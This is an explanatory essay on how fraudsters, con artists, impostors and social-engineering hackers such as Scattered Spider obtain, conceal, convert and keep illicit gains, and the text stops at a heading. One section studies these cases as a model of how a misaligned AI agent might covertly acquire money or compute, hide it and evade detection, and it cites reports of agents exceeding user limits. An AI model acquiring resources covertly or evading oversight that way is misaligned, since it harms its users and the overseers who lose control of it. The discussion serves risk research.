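# Fraudsters, con artists and criminal organizations: how skill becomes money and power without legitimacy

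## What does it take to gain money or power without legitimacy?

Fraudsters, con artists and criminal organizations gain money, property or influence by illegal means, chiefly deception, theft, violence and bribery. They range from individuals who work alone for an afternoon to enterprises that last for decades. Nobody knows how much they take. *In the Shadow* (Beckert and Wehinger, 2011), a survey of research on illegal markets, suggests that these markets may well bring in more than a trillion dollars a year. It also notes that sellers publish no accounts, that other researchers think the higher estimates are exaggerated, and that plain business fraud often does not count as a market.

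Fraudsters, con artists and criminal organisations differ from ordinary entrepreneurs and officials in lacking legitimacy, which is acceptance by law, institutions and the public as entitled to hold an office, a property or a role. Scholars of organisations have argued for decades over a stricter definition. In *Organizational Legitimacy*, Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues (2016) reviewed 1,299 publications and defined it as "the perceived appropriateness of an organization to a social system", judged by that system's rules, values, norms and definitions. Customers accept a long-established food company without thinking about it, and that acceptance is more secure than the approval of state inspectors who check it regularly. Deephouse and colleagues trace this idea to the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who observed in 1977 that an organisation with the expected outward features escapes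 questions about its conduct. Fraudsters want to escape those questions too. Because legitimacy depends on what other people believe, anyone who can copy its outward signs can enjoy its benefits for a while.

An outsider is a person or group that starts without office, inherited wealth or recognised standing. Conversion means turning a skill into money, or money into something usable such as property, labour or influence. It needs a name because it often fails. A skilled liar may not get anyone to pay, and someone with a lot of cash may struggle to find sellers who will accept it.

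### What a legitimate business gets for nothing

A bakery relies on institutions that it never has to build, though taxes pay for part of them. If a café fails to pay for its rolls, the baker can sue. If a rival smashes the windows, the police can arrest the rival. The takings go into a bank account in the firm's name. The baker can hire by advertising in the window, and can borrow by showing a bank the accounts and offering the ovens as security.

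An illegal business can't rely on the courts, and it also has to fear the police. The economist Peter Reuter describes the consequences in *The Organization of Illegal Markets* (National Institute of Justice, 1985). One is that such a business struggles to borrow. Lenders want audited books, but criminals keep as few records as possible because records are evidence, and no reputable auditor would sign them. An auditor who specialised in criminal clients would be the perfect informant, because he would know enough to ruin all of them. Lenders also want collateral, but no court will help them seize it. They are also lending to a person, because the business barely exists apart from the man who runs it. If he dies or goes to prison, his successors can deny the debt.

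Hiring is harder still. Employees know the most about the business, and Reuter took it as given that the police will usually let a minor figure stay free if he informs on a more important one. Every worker is therefore a danger to the boss and to the other workers. The boss can pay above the market rate, frighten people or hire relatives, but each of these has drawbacks. For instance, workers in a firm that punishes suspected informers will want extra pay for the risk of being wrongly suspected. The people available are often bad workers, too. One undercover policeman said he rose quickly in a New York numbers bank (an illegal lottery) because he could turn up on time.

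Reuter concluded that illegal firms tend to be smaller than legal ones in the same line of business. This was consistent with what he and a colleague had found when they studied New York's gambling and loansharking markets in the mid-1970s. Those markets had many small, short-lived operators, and an attempt by sports bookmakers to fix prices collapsed because the group could not find and coerce all of its competitors. New York was an imperfect test, because rivalry among its five Mafia families might have kept the markets open. Reuter argued on economic grounds that the result would hold elsewhere, though he granted that single groups had controlled some markets, especially where one police force monopolised enforcement and could sell exemption from it. Later work tends to support him. Beckert and Wehinger found criminal monopolies only in narrow areas, such as certain communities in southern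 Italy and certain quarters of Brazilian cities, and Reuter and Tonry (2020), in *Organized Crime*, judged that criminal organizations "are not enormously profitable".

### Four competences

Whoever lacks the bakery's advantages has to find substitutes, and four competences supply most of them.

**Exploiting trust** means getting people to hand something over willingly because they believe the other party is honest. In the 1820s the Scottish adventurer Gregor MacGregor sold land in Poyais, a Central American country that did not exist.

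**Controlling information** means deciding who learns what. A heroin wholesaler, for example, arranges his business so that the workers who dilute the drug never learn his name.

**Violence** takes the place of courts and police. A gang uses it to drive competing dealers out of a neighbourhood or to collect a debt that no judge would enforce.

**Corruption** lets criminals buy cooperation from officials who would otherwise threaten them. A police unit, for example, might leave an illegal firm alone in return for a share of its business.

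None of these is unique to criminals, and none requires brilliance. Dan Davies, a former Bank of England regulator who wrote a history of fraud, thinks films such as *The Sting* mislead people by showing swindlers as master psychologists. *The upside of commercial fraud* (Walker, 2019) reports his view that most are unimpressive people who exploit a weakness in a system, usually that nobody checks. Checking every fact could catch many frauds early, but the job is too big, so people rely on one another instead.

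That reliance varies from place to place, and so does the return on deceiving strangers. *Lying for Money* (Davies, 2018) contrasts Greek shipowners, who close multimillion-dollar deals on a handshake, with the Canadian stock markets of the 1980s, which were notorious for swindles. The shipowners deal only with people they know well, whereas Canadians trusted strangers by default, which made both honest business and fraud easier. The argument is good, but the evidence for it is thin. Davies concedes in a footnote that fraud is so hard to define and detect that it is impossible to establish whether Canada really had more of it.

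Criminals also need to trust one another, which is harder because no court enforces their bargains. Beckert and Wehinger describe an online market for stolen bank data whose administrators published the names of people who sold false data and could strip them of their "verified" status. Such arrangements fail when a seller plans to leave. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), an essay on Davies's book, recounts how dealers with good reputations on Silk Road, an online drug market, took a last round of payments, sent nothing and vanished. The site offered escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the goods arrive, but many buyers skipped it for a lower price.

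### Obtain, conceal, convert, keep

An illegal enterprise has to obtain, conceal, convert and keep its gains before anyone benefits. These steps need not happen in that order, and concealment usually has to start before there are any gains to hide.

To **obtain** is to get hold of money, goods or a position. A robber does this against the victim's will, whereas a fraud victim, as Davies points out, consents and makes the transfer himself. That is why a robbery victim calls the police at once, while a fraud victim may recommend the scheme to friends.

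To **conceal** a crime can mean hiding the act, the person behind it, or the fact that the act was a crime. The last is unique to fraud, which Davies says poses "a problem of denial as well as one of detection". When banks were submitting false figures for LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, regulators discussed the reporting problem with them in a committee and published the minutes, but nobody present seems to have thought of it as fraud.

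To **convert** is to turn the takings into something the holder can use, usually at a loss. Research that Beckert and Wehinger cite found that stolen goods sold for between 14 and 38 percent of their regular price, with steeper discounts for expensive items and large quantities. The thief must also pay any helpers from the proceeds. The discount disappears if the buyer does not know that the goods are stolen, so concealing their origin raises the price. Stolen goods often pass through several sellers, each more respectable than the one before.

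**Keeping** the proceeds means protecting them from police, rivals, partners and heirs, with no court to confirm who owns what. The owner of a legal firm can sell it or leave it to their children. According to the National Institute of Justice essay, an illegal business has little if any value apart from the person who built it, so its owner has much less to sell or leave.

### Kinds of fraud

Davies sorts frauds into four types by the sort of trust they abuse, running from the concrete to the abstract.

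A **long firm** is the simplest type of fraud. A business buys goods on credit, or borrows money, with no intention of paying. ("Long" here probably comes from an old word for "fraudulent".) The fraud works because trade depends on suppliers' credit. A sandwich seller needs bread in the morning but has no cash until lunchtime, so the baker delivers first and collects later. A baker who refused would lose customers.

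A **counterfeit** is a false document or object that backs up a false claim. Fake banknotes are the familiar example, but rock samples from a worthless mine are also counterfeits if a crooked geologist has tampered with them. The laboratory tests the samples honestly, and an adviser recommends the shares because of the laboratory's report. The investor thinks these are two independent opinions, but both rely on the tampered samples.

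In a **control fraud**, the people in charge of an organisation use it to rob its owners or creditors. They report profits that do not exist and use them to justify salaries, bonuses, share options and dividends for themselves, all lawful in form. This makes control fraud unusually attractive, because the thief hardly has to convert the stolen money, which already looks like legitimate income.

A **market crime** cheats a whole market rather than a particular victim, as insider trading and price-fixing cartels do. Davies admits this is the vaguest of his types, since conduct that is criminal in one country can be merely aggressive in another.

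The four types overlap, although Simon & Schuster, one of the book's publishers, says that every fraud, current or historical, belongs in one of them. For example, managers who report fictitious profits usually need false documents to support them, so their control fraud also involves a counterfeit. The types are more useful as a guide to what the victim trusted: a customer in a long firm, a piece of paper in a counterfeit, and an institution in a control fraud.

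### Crime by respectable people

People don't have to be outsiders to commit any of these crimes, and it helps not to be one. The sociologist Edwin Sutherland coined the term "white-collar crime" in a 1939 lecture, published as *White-Collar Criminality* (Sutherland, 1940). He attacked the view, then standard in criminology, that crime comes from poverty and the conditions around it. Criminologists held this view, he argued, because they drew their cases from the police, the criminal courts and the prisons, where respected businessmen seldom appeared. Less than two percent of the people sent to prison in a year belonged to the upper class. Regulators and civil courts handled businessmen's offences instead, with warnings and damages. In one short series of embezzlements known to an insurance company, 90 percent never reached a prosecutor, because prosecution would have made it harder to recover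 the money.

In one of Sutherland's examples, an officer of a grocery chain embezzled $600,000 in a year, six times what the chain lost annually to five hundred burglaries and robberies. In another, America's six most wanted "public enemies" together took $130,000 by burglary and robbery in 1938, while estimates put the financier Ivar Kreuger's thefts at $250 million. Sutherland picked spectacular cases and presented them as illustrations rather than proof. His definition of white-collar crime has drawn more criticism. He counted people as criminals even if no court had convicted them, so long as the evidence probably would have. The encyclopedia article *Crime* (2001) reports that scholars continued to disagree for the rest of the century about what the concept covers.

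Even on a narrower definition, thefts by insiders make it harder to measure what criminal skill can do. A bank president who loots his bank already has the position, signing authority and benefit of the doubt that an outsider would have to fake or buy. He owes his haul partly to that standing, so the largest thefts on record are not straightforward evidence of how much someone who starts with nothing can gain by deception.

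### Why AI researchers look at criminals

People who study the risks of AI have reason to study criminals, who are a rare sample of acters who had to gain resources that nobody thought they were entitled to. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser, code or a payment account, and it is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. A misaligned agent that sought money, influence or extra compute (the chips and electricity that AI systems run on) could not sue a debtor or call the police. It would have to acquire these resources, hide that it had done so, use them and keep them. The question is already partly practical. The *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, charts incidents with agents on two scales. One is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its user's limits,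 which includes acquiring or using resources not meant for it, and the other is what it did to escape detection.

Criminals are an imperfect guide to such a system. They have bodies that a court can lock up and accomplices who can inform on them. Researchers also disagree about whether intelligence alone brings power. The sample is biased too, because people mostly learn about criminals who failed. Davies notes that almost all the fraudsters in his book got caught, and a fraud that nobody noticed could not have been in it.

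## Why do intelligent people believe con artists and impostors?

*The Big Con* (Maurer, 1940) is the classic account of the confidence trick, a fraud built on winning the victim's trust. Maurer, a linguist who had set out to study criminal slang, learned the methods of American con men by talking to them, because libraries and police records didn't have the facts. He changed names and some circumstances to protect people, and asked in his will for his files to be destroyed, so nobody can check much of what the con men told him.

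### The ten stages

Maurer found that the elaborate tricks all went through the same ten stages. The stages are easiest to follow in a trick called the wire. Biblio-excerptise's *The American Confidence Man*, a set of notes on a later edition of Maurer's book, summarises this trick.

1. The con men find a well-to-do stranger and look into his circumstances.
2. One of them, the "roper", befriends the victim, whom con men call the "mark".
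3. The roper introduces him to an "insideman", who poses as a disgruntled manager in a telegraph office.
4. The insideman explains that he can hold back racing results for a few minutes, so a friend could bet on a horse that has already won.
5. The mark tries this and wins real money.
6. The con men work out exactly how much he can raise.
7. They send him home to fetch it.
8. He bets it in a fake betting shop and loses, apparently through a mistake.
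9. They get him out of the way quietly.
10. They keep the police from acting, usually by bribery.

The small win in the fifth stage does the most to persuade a careful person, who wants to try a scheme before trusting it. The con men let him try it, but his win doesn't show that the leak of racing results is real, because a staged leak would also pay out at this point.

The fake betting shop is an example of a "big store", a sham business whose customers are all accomplices. Maurer traced the idea to Ben Marks, who ran a crooked card game on the streets of Cheyenne, Wyoming, after the railway arrived in 1867. Marks had too much competition outdoors, so he opened a shop with attractive goods in the window, all priced at a dollar, and card games inside. The goods never left the shop. Around 1900 Buck Boatwright, who staged fixed boxing matches in Missouri and Kansas, began putting the stake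 money in a safe where the mark could watch it pile up. An assistant took the notes out through a second door at the back and gave them to another accomplice, who bet them again. By Maurer's day swindlers running a big store could take $75,000 from a man without his realising he had been swindled.

An intelligent mark would find nothing wrong with a fake betting shop however closely he looked, because the con men controlled everything he could inspect. He also wanted to know whether the bet was safe, and it had not occurred to him to ask whether the shop was real.

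### Keeping the victim quiet

In the boxing version, the mark bet on a fight that he believed was fixed in his favour. In the sixth round his fighter fell, spurting blood from his mouth, and a "doctor" pronounced him dead. Prize fighting was illegal in most states, so the mark fled for fear of a manslaughter charge.

*On Cooling the Mark Out*, by the sociologist Erving Goffman (1952), describes how, when a mark would not go quietly, one con man would stay behind to console him and talk him into accepting the loss. Goffman thought the money explained only part of the victim's anger. Many marks, especially in America, prided themselves on being shrewd in business, and a "sure thing" was a chance to prove it. By investing, the mark committed himself to the belief that he was a smart man, and when the money went he had no excuse left, so the con man had to supply one. Goffman was mainly interested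 in how employers, restaurants and rejected suitors handle the same kind of disappointment, so he offered this as an interpretation and did not test it on victims. It suggests why intelligence is a poor defence, since people who think themselves clever have more to prove. Salon (1999), reviewing a reprint of Maurer, observed that the con man relies on his victims thinking they are too sharp to fool.

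Shame also protects the con man afterwards. Con men and police officials both told Maurer that about nine victims in ten never complained, though that is an estimate by interested parties. The historian Amy Reading, interviewed for The Christian Science Monitor's *A victim turns the tables on con men*, said that victims felt humiliated and that many feared prosecution because they had thought they were cheating somebody else. Her book is about an exception, a Texas rancher who lost heavily in 1919, told everyone, and then hunted down the gang.

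Maurer concluded that a con man prospers only through the "fundamental dishonesty of his victim", and repeated the saying that you can't cheat an honest man. This is true of the tricks he studied, because the con men built them around an illegal offer, but many other frauds cheat honest people.

### Seven levers

*Understanding Scam Victims* (Stajano and Wilson, 2011) gives a broader list of seven principles, drawn from the BBC programme *The Real Hustle*. The programme's team played hundreds of scams on members of the public, filmed them secretly and gave the money back. Frank Stajano is a computer security researcher, and Paul Wilson co-presented the programme.

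*Distraction* means that people focused on one thing miss others. For example, a young woman looking for work never suspected that the whole recruitment agency was fake. *Social compliance* is the habit of obeying authority, which led a jeweller to hand a necklace and cash to a fake policeman who said they were evidence. The *herd* principle is that people relax when others seem to share the risk. In three-card monte, where a player bets on which of three face-down cards is the winner, most of the excited crowd works for the dealer.

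*Dishonesty* is the lever Maurer described. For example, people who buy goods they believe are stolen can't easily go to the police. Con artists exploit *kindness* with sob stories and fake disaster appeals. *Need and greed* covers anything the victim badly wants. Stajano and Wilson stress that the victim may be desperate rather than greedy, for instance because he needs surgery he can't afford. *Time* means hurrying people so that they rely on a rule of thumb instead of reasoning.

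Other researchers arrived at similar lists using different methods. The psychologist Robert Cialdini worked undercover among salespeople, and Stephen Lea and colleagues interviewed victims of postal scams. Cialdini's list also includes people's desire to stay consistent with what they have already done, which Stajano and Wilson left out. This principle fits Maurer's stages well, since each small step makes it harder for the mark to stop at the next.

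Stajano and Wilson argue that scams using these principles succeed because the victims are human, not because they are gullible. The evidence is weaker than the list suggests. They acknowledge that the material began as a television show, not a controlled experiment. A list drawn from successful scams also can't show how many people would have walked away or which principle had the most effect.

### Why an implausible email can pay

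Some fraudsters seem to make no effort to be believed. Most recipients laugh at the "Nigerian" or 419 scam, in which a stranger writes to offer a share of a hidden fortune and then asks for one advance payment after another. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley looked at a website that collects such emails and found that 51 percent named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34 percent named some other West African country. He asked why people inventive enough to make up wicked in-laws and secret deposit boxes did not also lie about the country.

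He argued that sending a million emails costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a long correspondence, so a person who catches on halfway wastes the scammer's time. He called such people false positives, as in a medical test that wrongly reports a disease.

Suppose a scammer writes to 100,000 people, of whom only ten would ever pay. Each payer brings a net gain of $2,000, and each failed correspondence costs $20 of labour. He can send a sober, plausible email or an absurd one. (The numbers are invented to show the mechanism.)

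| | Sober email | Absurd email |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 1,000 | 60 |
| People who eventually pay | 8 | 5 |
| Gain from payers | $16,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost of failed correspondence | $19,840 | $1,100 |
| Result | $3,840 loss | $8,900 profit |

The absurd email loses the fraudster three payers, but it is still the better choice because it also filters out 937 people who would have wasted his time. A reply is worth pursuing only if the chance of payment is greater than C/(G + C), where G is the gain from a payer and C is the cost of a failure. Here that is 20/2,020, or about one in 101. One in twelve people who reply to the absurd email pays, compared with about one in 313 of the extra 940 who answer only the sober email.

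Herley wrote the expected return as

(d × tp × G − (1 − d) × fp × C) × N

where N is the number of people, d the fraction of them who would pay, tp the fraction of payers whom the scammer pursues, and fp the fraction of everyone else whom he pursues. In the example d is 1/10,000. With the sober email tp is 0.8 and fp is about 0.01, which looks like excellent aim, but one percent of nearly 100,000 people is far too many.

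Under the formula, when potential victims become rarer, the share of people a fraudster can profitably defraud falls even faster. In one of Herley's worked cases, the gain is nine times the cost and the scammer picks his targets with fairly good judgement. If the share of potential victims in the population falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, the share he can profitably defraud falls from 8.18 percent to 0.34 percent, to about one twenty-fourth of what it was. Luck also matters, since someone who spends $20 an attempt and succeeds once in a thousand has a 60 percent chance of spending $10,000 before finding a single victim.

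This is a good explanation, but Herley deduced it and did not measure how many people answered or paid after receiving different emails. Scammers who copied one another's letters would produce the same pattern. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, objects that the argument is circular and that victims are overconfident rather than gullible, because they think they can handle the situation despite warnings from friends and banks. The objection to "gullible" is fair, but the filter still works as long as people who answer an absurd email are more likely than others to pay, whatever their reason.

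The filter matters less as conversation gets cheaper. If software could carry on the correspondence for nearly nothing, C would approach zero and a scammer could answer everyone. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason he might still be choosy. Defenders now run AI systems that pose as victims to learn which bank accounts scammers use. A scammer who trusts a decoy can lose an account as well as his time. In the paper's simulations, scamming became unprofitable once decoys were common enough, but this result depends on the values chosen for the model.

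### Who falls for fraud?

American consumers reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, according to government figures that Satyam and colleagues cite. In a survey reported in InvestmentNews' *Advisors face an awareness gap*, 72 percent of respondents said a fraudster had targeted them at some point. Of those targeted, 54 percent had interacted with the fraudster, and roughly a third of those who interacted lost money. Out of every 100 respondents, about 33 ignored the approach, 26 engaged but kept their money, and 13 lost some.

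Everyday habits affect how often fraudsters get a chance. DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2025) studied this in older Americans in *Do older adults' "routine activities" increase fraud risk?* They surveyed 905 people whom the US Postal Inspection Service had identified as victims, and those who answered calls from unknown numbers or entered sweepstakes had suffered more frauds, according to InvestmentNews' *Loneliness, risk-taking makes older Americans prime fraud targets, Finra says* (2025). Everyone in the sample was already a victim, so the result can't show how victims differ from other people. Fraud isn't confined to older people, as Jason (2025) pointed out in *Is 25% a year a winning investment?*, a column on a survey of investors of all ages.

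The FINRA Foundation, an educational charity set up by the body that oversees US brokers, conducted that survey of 2,861 Americans with investments outside their retirement accounts. It described an investment with a guaranteed, risk-free return of 25 percent a year. No honest seller could offer this, yet half the investors failed to see the warning signs. Income made little difference, with Finance Magnates reporting a gap of only 4 percent between lower and higher earners.

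### Does expertise protect?

Financial knowledge seems to offer some protection against fraud. In 2019 the FINRA Foundation reported that people who had low financial literacy or were socially isolated were more likely to lose money to a fraudster. Its later research found that people with higher financial literacy were better at identifying fraud, and that people who knew about particular schemes were more likely to avoid losing money.

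Experience and confidence may not protect people from fraud. Financial Planning's *Highly confident investors struggle to detect fraud, FINRA finds* describes a poll in which more than 1,000 adults read an invented sales pitch with many hallmarks of fraud. Although 71 percent had expressed high confidence in their ability to detect fraud, 63 percent said they would "definitely" or "probably" invest. Existing investors and people with higher incomes missed the signs more often than others. Because the offer was hypothetical, the poll probably overstates how many would have paid.

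Knowledge can also bring people closer to fraud. In *Retail Investors and Investment Fraud Victims* (2025), a statistical study of a national sample, financially literate investors shared several characteristics with fraud victims. They traded more often than even overconfident investors and kept more of their money in shares. Someone who looks at many investments will come across more bad ones. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Education Foundation Finds Social Media Investors Face High Fraud Risks* reports that among investors targeted by scams, almost 70 percent of those who followed investment advice on social media lost money, compared with almost 30 percent of the others. Those who followed such advice also rated their knowledge highly but did badly on tests of it. They may differ from other investors in many other ways, so social media may not account for the whole gap.

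These surveys cover ordinary investors, but specialists are fooled too. Professional investors trusted Bernard Madoff for years, and a well-known case comes from art history. Abraham Bredius, a former director of the Mauritshuis museum in The Hague, was a leading authority on Dutch painting. In 1937, at the age of 82, he examined a picture of Christ at supper in Emmaus and declared it a masterpiece by Johannes Vermeer. A museum in Rotterdam acquired it for about 520,000 guilders. Han van Meegeren, a Dutch painter whom critics had dismissed, had forged it.

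Van Meegeren had painted on a genuine seventeenth-century canvas and mixed his colours with a synthetic resin that hardened when he baked it, so that the paint resisted the usual test with alcohol. He also chose his subject shrewdly. Scholars knew of one early religious painting by Vermeer and wondered whether there had been others, and the forgery seemed to be one. Someone who knew less about Vermeer would have been less excited to see it. Not all experts were fooled. Agents of the art dealer Joseph Duveen saw the picture in the same year and cabled New York that it was a "rotten fake". The truth came out only in 1945, when the Dutch authorities arrested van Meegeren for selling a Vermeer to Hermann Göring, and he confessed to forgery to escape a charge of collaborating with the Nazis.

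### Impostors

Impostors invent a history for themselves, as Van Meegeren did for a painting, and some of the most successful mixed in a good deal of truth. Gregor MacGregor, who sold land in Poyais, really had been a general in Venezuela's war of independence, and a local king had granted him land on the Mosquito Coast, in what is now Honduras. But he invented the country he said was there, including its capital city, parliament and bank. He called himself its "Cazique", or prince, and published a guidebook of more than 300 pages.

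In 1822 Gregor MacGregor raised a loan of £200,000 in London for Poyais, a country he had invented. The bonds paid 6 percent, about double the return on British government debt, and investors were then eagerly buying the bonds of new South American states that few of them had seen. Around 250 settlers sailed in two ships, some having exchanged their savings for Poyais banknotes. They found jungle and a few ruins. Roughly 180 of them died, mostly of tropical disease, and fewer than 50 returned to Britain. Some of the survivors publicly defended MacGregor and blamed his associates. He moved to France and tried the scheme again, and a French court acquitted him in 1826. He died in Venezuela in 1845, with a general's pension. His settlers were tradesmen and farmers hoping for a better life, which is evidence against the claim that only dishonest people can be cheated.

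The American impostor Ferdinand Demara wanted the roles he played more than the money. In 1951 he joined the Royal Canadian Navy as a surgeon, using the papers of a real doctor, Joseph Cyr, and served on a destroyer in the Korean War. The navy was short of doctors and took him quickly. Once he had the post, nobody had reason to ask about his degree. He reportedly operated on several wounded Koreans, who survived. Newspaper stories about the heroic surgeon reached the real Dr Cyr, and the navy sent Demara home without prosecuting him. The best stories about him call for some caution, because they come from a biography that relied heavily on his own word.

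Anna Sorokin, a Russian-born former fashion intern, posed in New York as a German heiress called Anna Delvey. She tipped hotel staff in hundred-dollar bills and promised friends that her bank transfers were on the way. She used forged bank statements to apply for loans of more than $20 million to open an arts club. Her success depended on how much each lender checked. One bank turned down the large loan but let her overdraw $100,000, which she did not repay. When an investment firm proposed sending someone to Europe to verify her fortune, she withdrew her application. In 2019 a jury convicted her of offences that included stealing more than $200,000.

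Frank Abagnale is more famous than any of them. In *Catch Me If You Can* (1980), later a Steven Spielberg film, he claimed that before the age of 21 he had posed as an airline pilot, a doctor and a lawyer and cashed $2.5 million in bad cheques. In 1978, reporters had already called the institutions he named and found no trace of him. In 2020, the writer Alan Logan used public records to show that Abagnale had spent most of those years in a New York prison. Logan could document less than $1,500 in bad cheques. Abagnale did commit frauds, but his most profitable deception was probably the story itself, which brought him decades of paid lectures on fraud prevention. Experts believed it too. Stajano and Wilson cite his anecdote about visiting a firm that had hired cheap programmers without checking them as evidence that distraction works on highly educated executives.

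### North Korea's remote workers

The danger Abagnale described in his anecdote, of hiring a programmer nobody has checked, has since become real on a large scale. North Korea places skilled programmers, many of them based in China and Russia, in online jobs under false identities and takes most of their pay. A United Nations panel estimated in 2024 that these workers earned between $250 million and $600 million a year. Figures from US criminal cases are smaller but better documented.

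Christina Chapman of Arizona pleaded guilty in February 2025 and was sentenced to 102 months in prison that July. According to the Justice Department, she had helped workers get jobs at 309 American companies and two foreign ones, using 68 stolen identities. The employers mailed laptops to what they thought were the new employees' homes. Chapman kept the laptops running in her own house, and the workers controlled them from abroad, so they appeared to be connecting from the United States. The scheme brought in more than $17 million, an average of about $55,000 per company, which is less than many programmers earn in a year.

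In a separate Massachusetts indictment, made public in June 2025, prosecutors said more than 80 Americans' identities had been used to get jobs at over 100 companies. The organisers had set up shell companies with websites to make the workers look legitimate. The victims' legal and repair costs came to at least $3 million.

These impostors had an advantage over Demara because they could do the job. A programming test measures a candidate's skill but doesn't verify his identity. The employer then pays him an ordinary salary, so no sudden loss alerts the employer to the fraud. Some workers took more than their salaries. In 2025, prosecutors in Georgia charged four North Koreans with using such jobs to steal more than $900,000 in cryptocurrency.

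The state could supply trained workers and keep them beyond the reach of American courts, which no lone con artist can do. But it still needed helpers abroad, and the people who went to prison in these cases were the helpers the police could find. Two Americans who pleaded guilty in Georgia in November 2025 had even taken drug tests in the workers' place. In February 2026 a Washington court gave a five-year prison sentence to Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who had supplied stolen identities and arranged for Americans to host the laptops.

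## How do hackers get past security by deceiving people?

Social engineering means getting past a security system by deceiving the people who operate it. North Korea's remote workers did it by getting hired, but most hackers who use it phone or write to someone who already has access and ask for help.

Hackers gain the most by deceiving someone who can reset a password or approve a payment. Even a company with expensive security software needs someone who can let employees back in when they forget passwords or lose phones. In a large firm, that person works on an IT help desk and has usually never met the caller, so he has to judge who it is from a name, a job title, perhaps a staff number, and whether the caller sounds right. A stranger can find out or buy most of these details.

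Caution also annoys many innocent people. Suppose, for illustration, that one caller in 10,000 is an impostor and a help-desk worker turns away the 1 percent of callers who seem a little odd. Even if he catches every impostor, he will refuse about 100 genuine colleagues for each one. Herley's false positives waste the email scammer's time, but here they burden the defender. A rejected impostor can also call back and try another worker.

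### Kevin Mitnick

Kevin Mitnick became the best-known hacker in America largely through such phone calls. He had already served a year in prison for breaking into a computer company's network when he went on the run in 1992. Over the next two years or so, he copied secret source code from firms including Motorola, Nokia and Sun Microsystems. In his memoir, *Ghost in the Wires* (2011), he describes posing as a colleague and talking a Motorola employee into sending him the code for a new mobile phone. He told a US Senate committee in 2000 that deceiving people worked so well that he rarely needed a technical attack. Mitnick is the main source for these stories, but unlike Abagnale's, they are supported by a criminal case in which he pleaded guilty.

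Kevin Mitnick does not seem to have sold the code he stole. While in hiding, he lived on ordinary computer jobs under false names, at a Denver law firm and a Seattle hospital. The FBI caught him in North Carolina in 1995, and he spent about five years in custody. The companies he hacked put their losses at hundreds of millions of dollars, but the judge ordered him to repay only $4,125. He made most of his money from hacking later and legally, as a security consultant and part-owner of KnowBe4, a company that sells training in how to resist deception by hackers.

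### The Twitter takeover

On 15 July 2020 the Twitter accounts of Joe Biden, Barack Obama, Bill Gates and Elon Musk all posted a link to a bitcoin wallet and promised that anyone who sent money would get more back. According to Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020), hackers had telephoned a small number of employees and obtained their login details. Some of these employees could not manage customers' accounts, but their logins let the hackers read about the company's internal processes. The hackers used that knowledge to deceive other employees who could. They targeted 130 accounts, posted from 45 and opened the private messages of 36.

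They could have impersonated a presidential candidate four months before an election, but they used their access to ask for bitcoin. Their wallet received 426 transfers worth a little over $117,000, or about $275 each. Some of the group also sold access to accounts, and one British buyer, Joseph O'Connor, agreed to pay $10,000 for one.

The organiser, Graham Ivan Clark of Florida, was 17 when police arrested him. He pleaded guilty in March 2021 in return for three years in a juvenile facility and three more under supervision, as Sean Lyngaas reported in *Twitter hacker pleads guilty, sentenced to 3 years*. O'Connor received a five-year sentence in 2023, only partly for the Twitter hack. He had also helped steal about $794,000 in cryptocurrency in 2019 by SIM swapping, or taking over someone's phone number by linking it to another SIM card, according to the IRS's *U.K. citizen sentenced to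 five years for cybercrime offenses* (2023). The thieves used the phone numbers of a cryptocurrency company's executives to get into its systems.

Neither crime accounts for all of O'Connor's money. Mrs Justice Hill's judgment in *Director of Public Prosecutions v Joseph James O'Connor & Ors* (2025) concerned cryptocurrency worth about £4.1 million in accounts that two other men had opened for him. He had met them playing the video game *Call of Duty*, and one said he had done it for £30. Police could not trace the money to a particular crime, but Hill inferred that it came from crime because of the borrowed names, the efforts to disguise the money's path and O'Connor's lack of lawful income. O'Connor agreed to an order taking all of it.

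### Scattered Spider

The name Scattered Spider refers to a loose set of young, mostly English-speaking hackers. A security company coined the name, and British prosecutors told a court they saw Scattered Spider as more a pattern of behaviour than a defined group, according to Geo News' *'Scattered Spider' hackers jailed for London transport cyberattack* (2026). The pattern includes phoning a company's help desk posing as an employee, or phoning employees posing as the help desk, according to Help Net Security's *Scattered Spider members jailed over Transport for London hack* (2026).

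In September 2023 hackers reportedly got into the casino company MGM Resorts by calling its help desk. Slot machines and hotel bookings failed for days. MGM did not pay a ransom and put the cost at about $100 million. Hackers attacked its rival Caesars at about the same time, and Caesars reportedly paid a ransom of around $15 million. In April 2025 hackers attacked the British retailer Marks and Spencer. Its chairman told Parliament that the intruders had impersonated someone and got in through an outside contractor. The firm stopped taking online orders for more than six weeks and expected to lose about £300 million in profit.

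Investigators and reporters have linked both attacks to Scattered Spider. In July 2025 British police arrested four people aged between 17 and 20 over the attacks on Marks and Spencer and two other retailers, and that September a teenager surrendered to police in Las Vegas over the attacks on the casinos. In August 2025 a US court sentenced Noah Urban, a Florida man whom prosecutors tied to the group, to ten years in prison and ordered him to repay $13 million.

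Thalha Jubair, 18, and Owen Flowers, 17, hacked Transport for London (TfL), which runs the capital's public transport, on 31 August 2024. They had bought or found partial login details on criminal marketplaces, and then asked for a reset of the second security check, which protects an account if someone steals its password. This took several attempts, a senior police officer said in Infosecurity Magazine's *"Selfish Bravado" Behind TfL Cyber-Attack* (2026). For the next few days they worked up to 16 hours at a stretch, Jubair in his parents' flat and Flowers in his grandmother's house. TfL ended the attack by disconnecting its own network. It lost £29 million, and 148 of its systems stopped working.

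Police arrested Flowers on 6 September 2024 while he was attacking two American hospital groups. They arrested him and Jubair a year later, and in July 2026 a judge sentenced each to five and a half years. The TfL attack was the only crime in the case for which both were convicted, though Flowers also admitted the hospital attacks. The Hacker News' *Two Scattered Spider Hackers Get 5.5 Years Each* (2026) reports that Jubair still faces charges in New Jersey.

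Britain's National Crime Agency, in *Two sentenced for hacking Transport for London*, claims that its action against the two hackers "effectively halted the group's criminal activity", and cites Microsoft's view that the arrests badly weakened the group. But the agency is judging its own work, and a loose group can continue after losing members. Hackers attacked Marks and Spencer seven months after the first arrest of Flowers, one of the pair.

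### Access is not wealth

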